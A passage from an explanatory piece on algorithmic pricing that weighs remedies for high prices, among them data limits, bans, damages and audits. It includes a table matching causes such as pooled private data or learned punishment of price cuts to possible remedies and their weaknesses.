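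A more serious drawback of restricting public data is that it could replace one cause of high prices with another. A program that cannot see its rival's past prices cannot learn to punish price cuts, but it may misjudge demand and set prices too high as a result.

A complete ban would also eliminate benefits, such as the lower rents that software users charged during the recession. And a ban would be easy to evade if it depended on the definition of an algorithm, since a manager can follow a rival's price with a spreadsheet. Damages avoid some of these problems because they leave the choice of software to the seller. In Garra's simulations, the penalties applied mainly when prices stayed above the competitive level and shrank as prices came down. Damages work only if the court can estimate that level.

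The choice of remedy therefore depends on why prices are high.

| Cause of high prices | Remedy that could stop it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier pools competitors' private data | Limits on private data; existing law on agreements | Public or older data may be enough to coordinate |
| Supplier maximises customers' joint profit | Inspecting the code; requiring separate profit maximisation | The goal may be hard to identify in a trained model |
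| Programs learn to punish price cuts | Swap-regret audit; pricing wrapper; no memory of rivals' prices | Audits need a lot of data and good cost estimates |
| A program is committed to following a rival's price | Limits on using rivals' current prices; audit | Price matching becomes harder, including matching of price cuts |
| An optimiser commits to high prices against a learner | Audit of both sellers | Limits on data do nothing, because the optimiser's prices ignore the rival |
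| Sellers misjudge demand | Independent price trials; better feedback from platforms; audit | Sellers may prefer not to correct the mistake |

Limits on private data are the easiest of these remedies to enforce, and the RealPage settlement and the two state laws focus on shared software and the data it uses. These measures do little about independent programs. The audit covers the widest range of causes for those programs, but a regulator would first have to try it in a market with frequent sales, known costs and sellers who already vary their prices at random.
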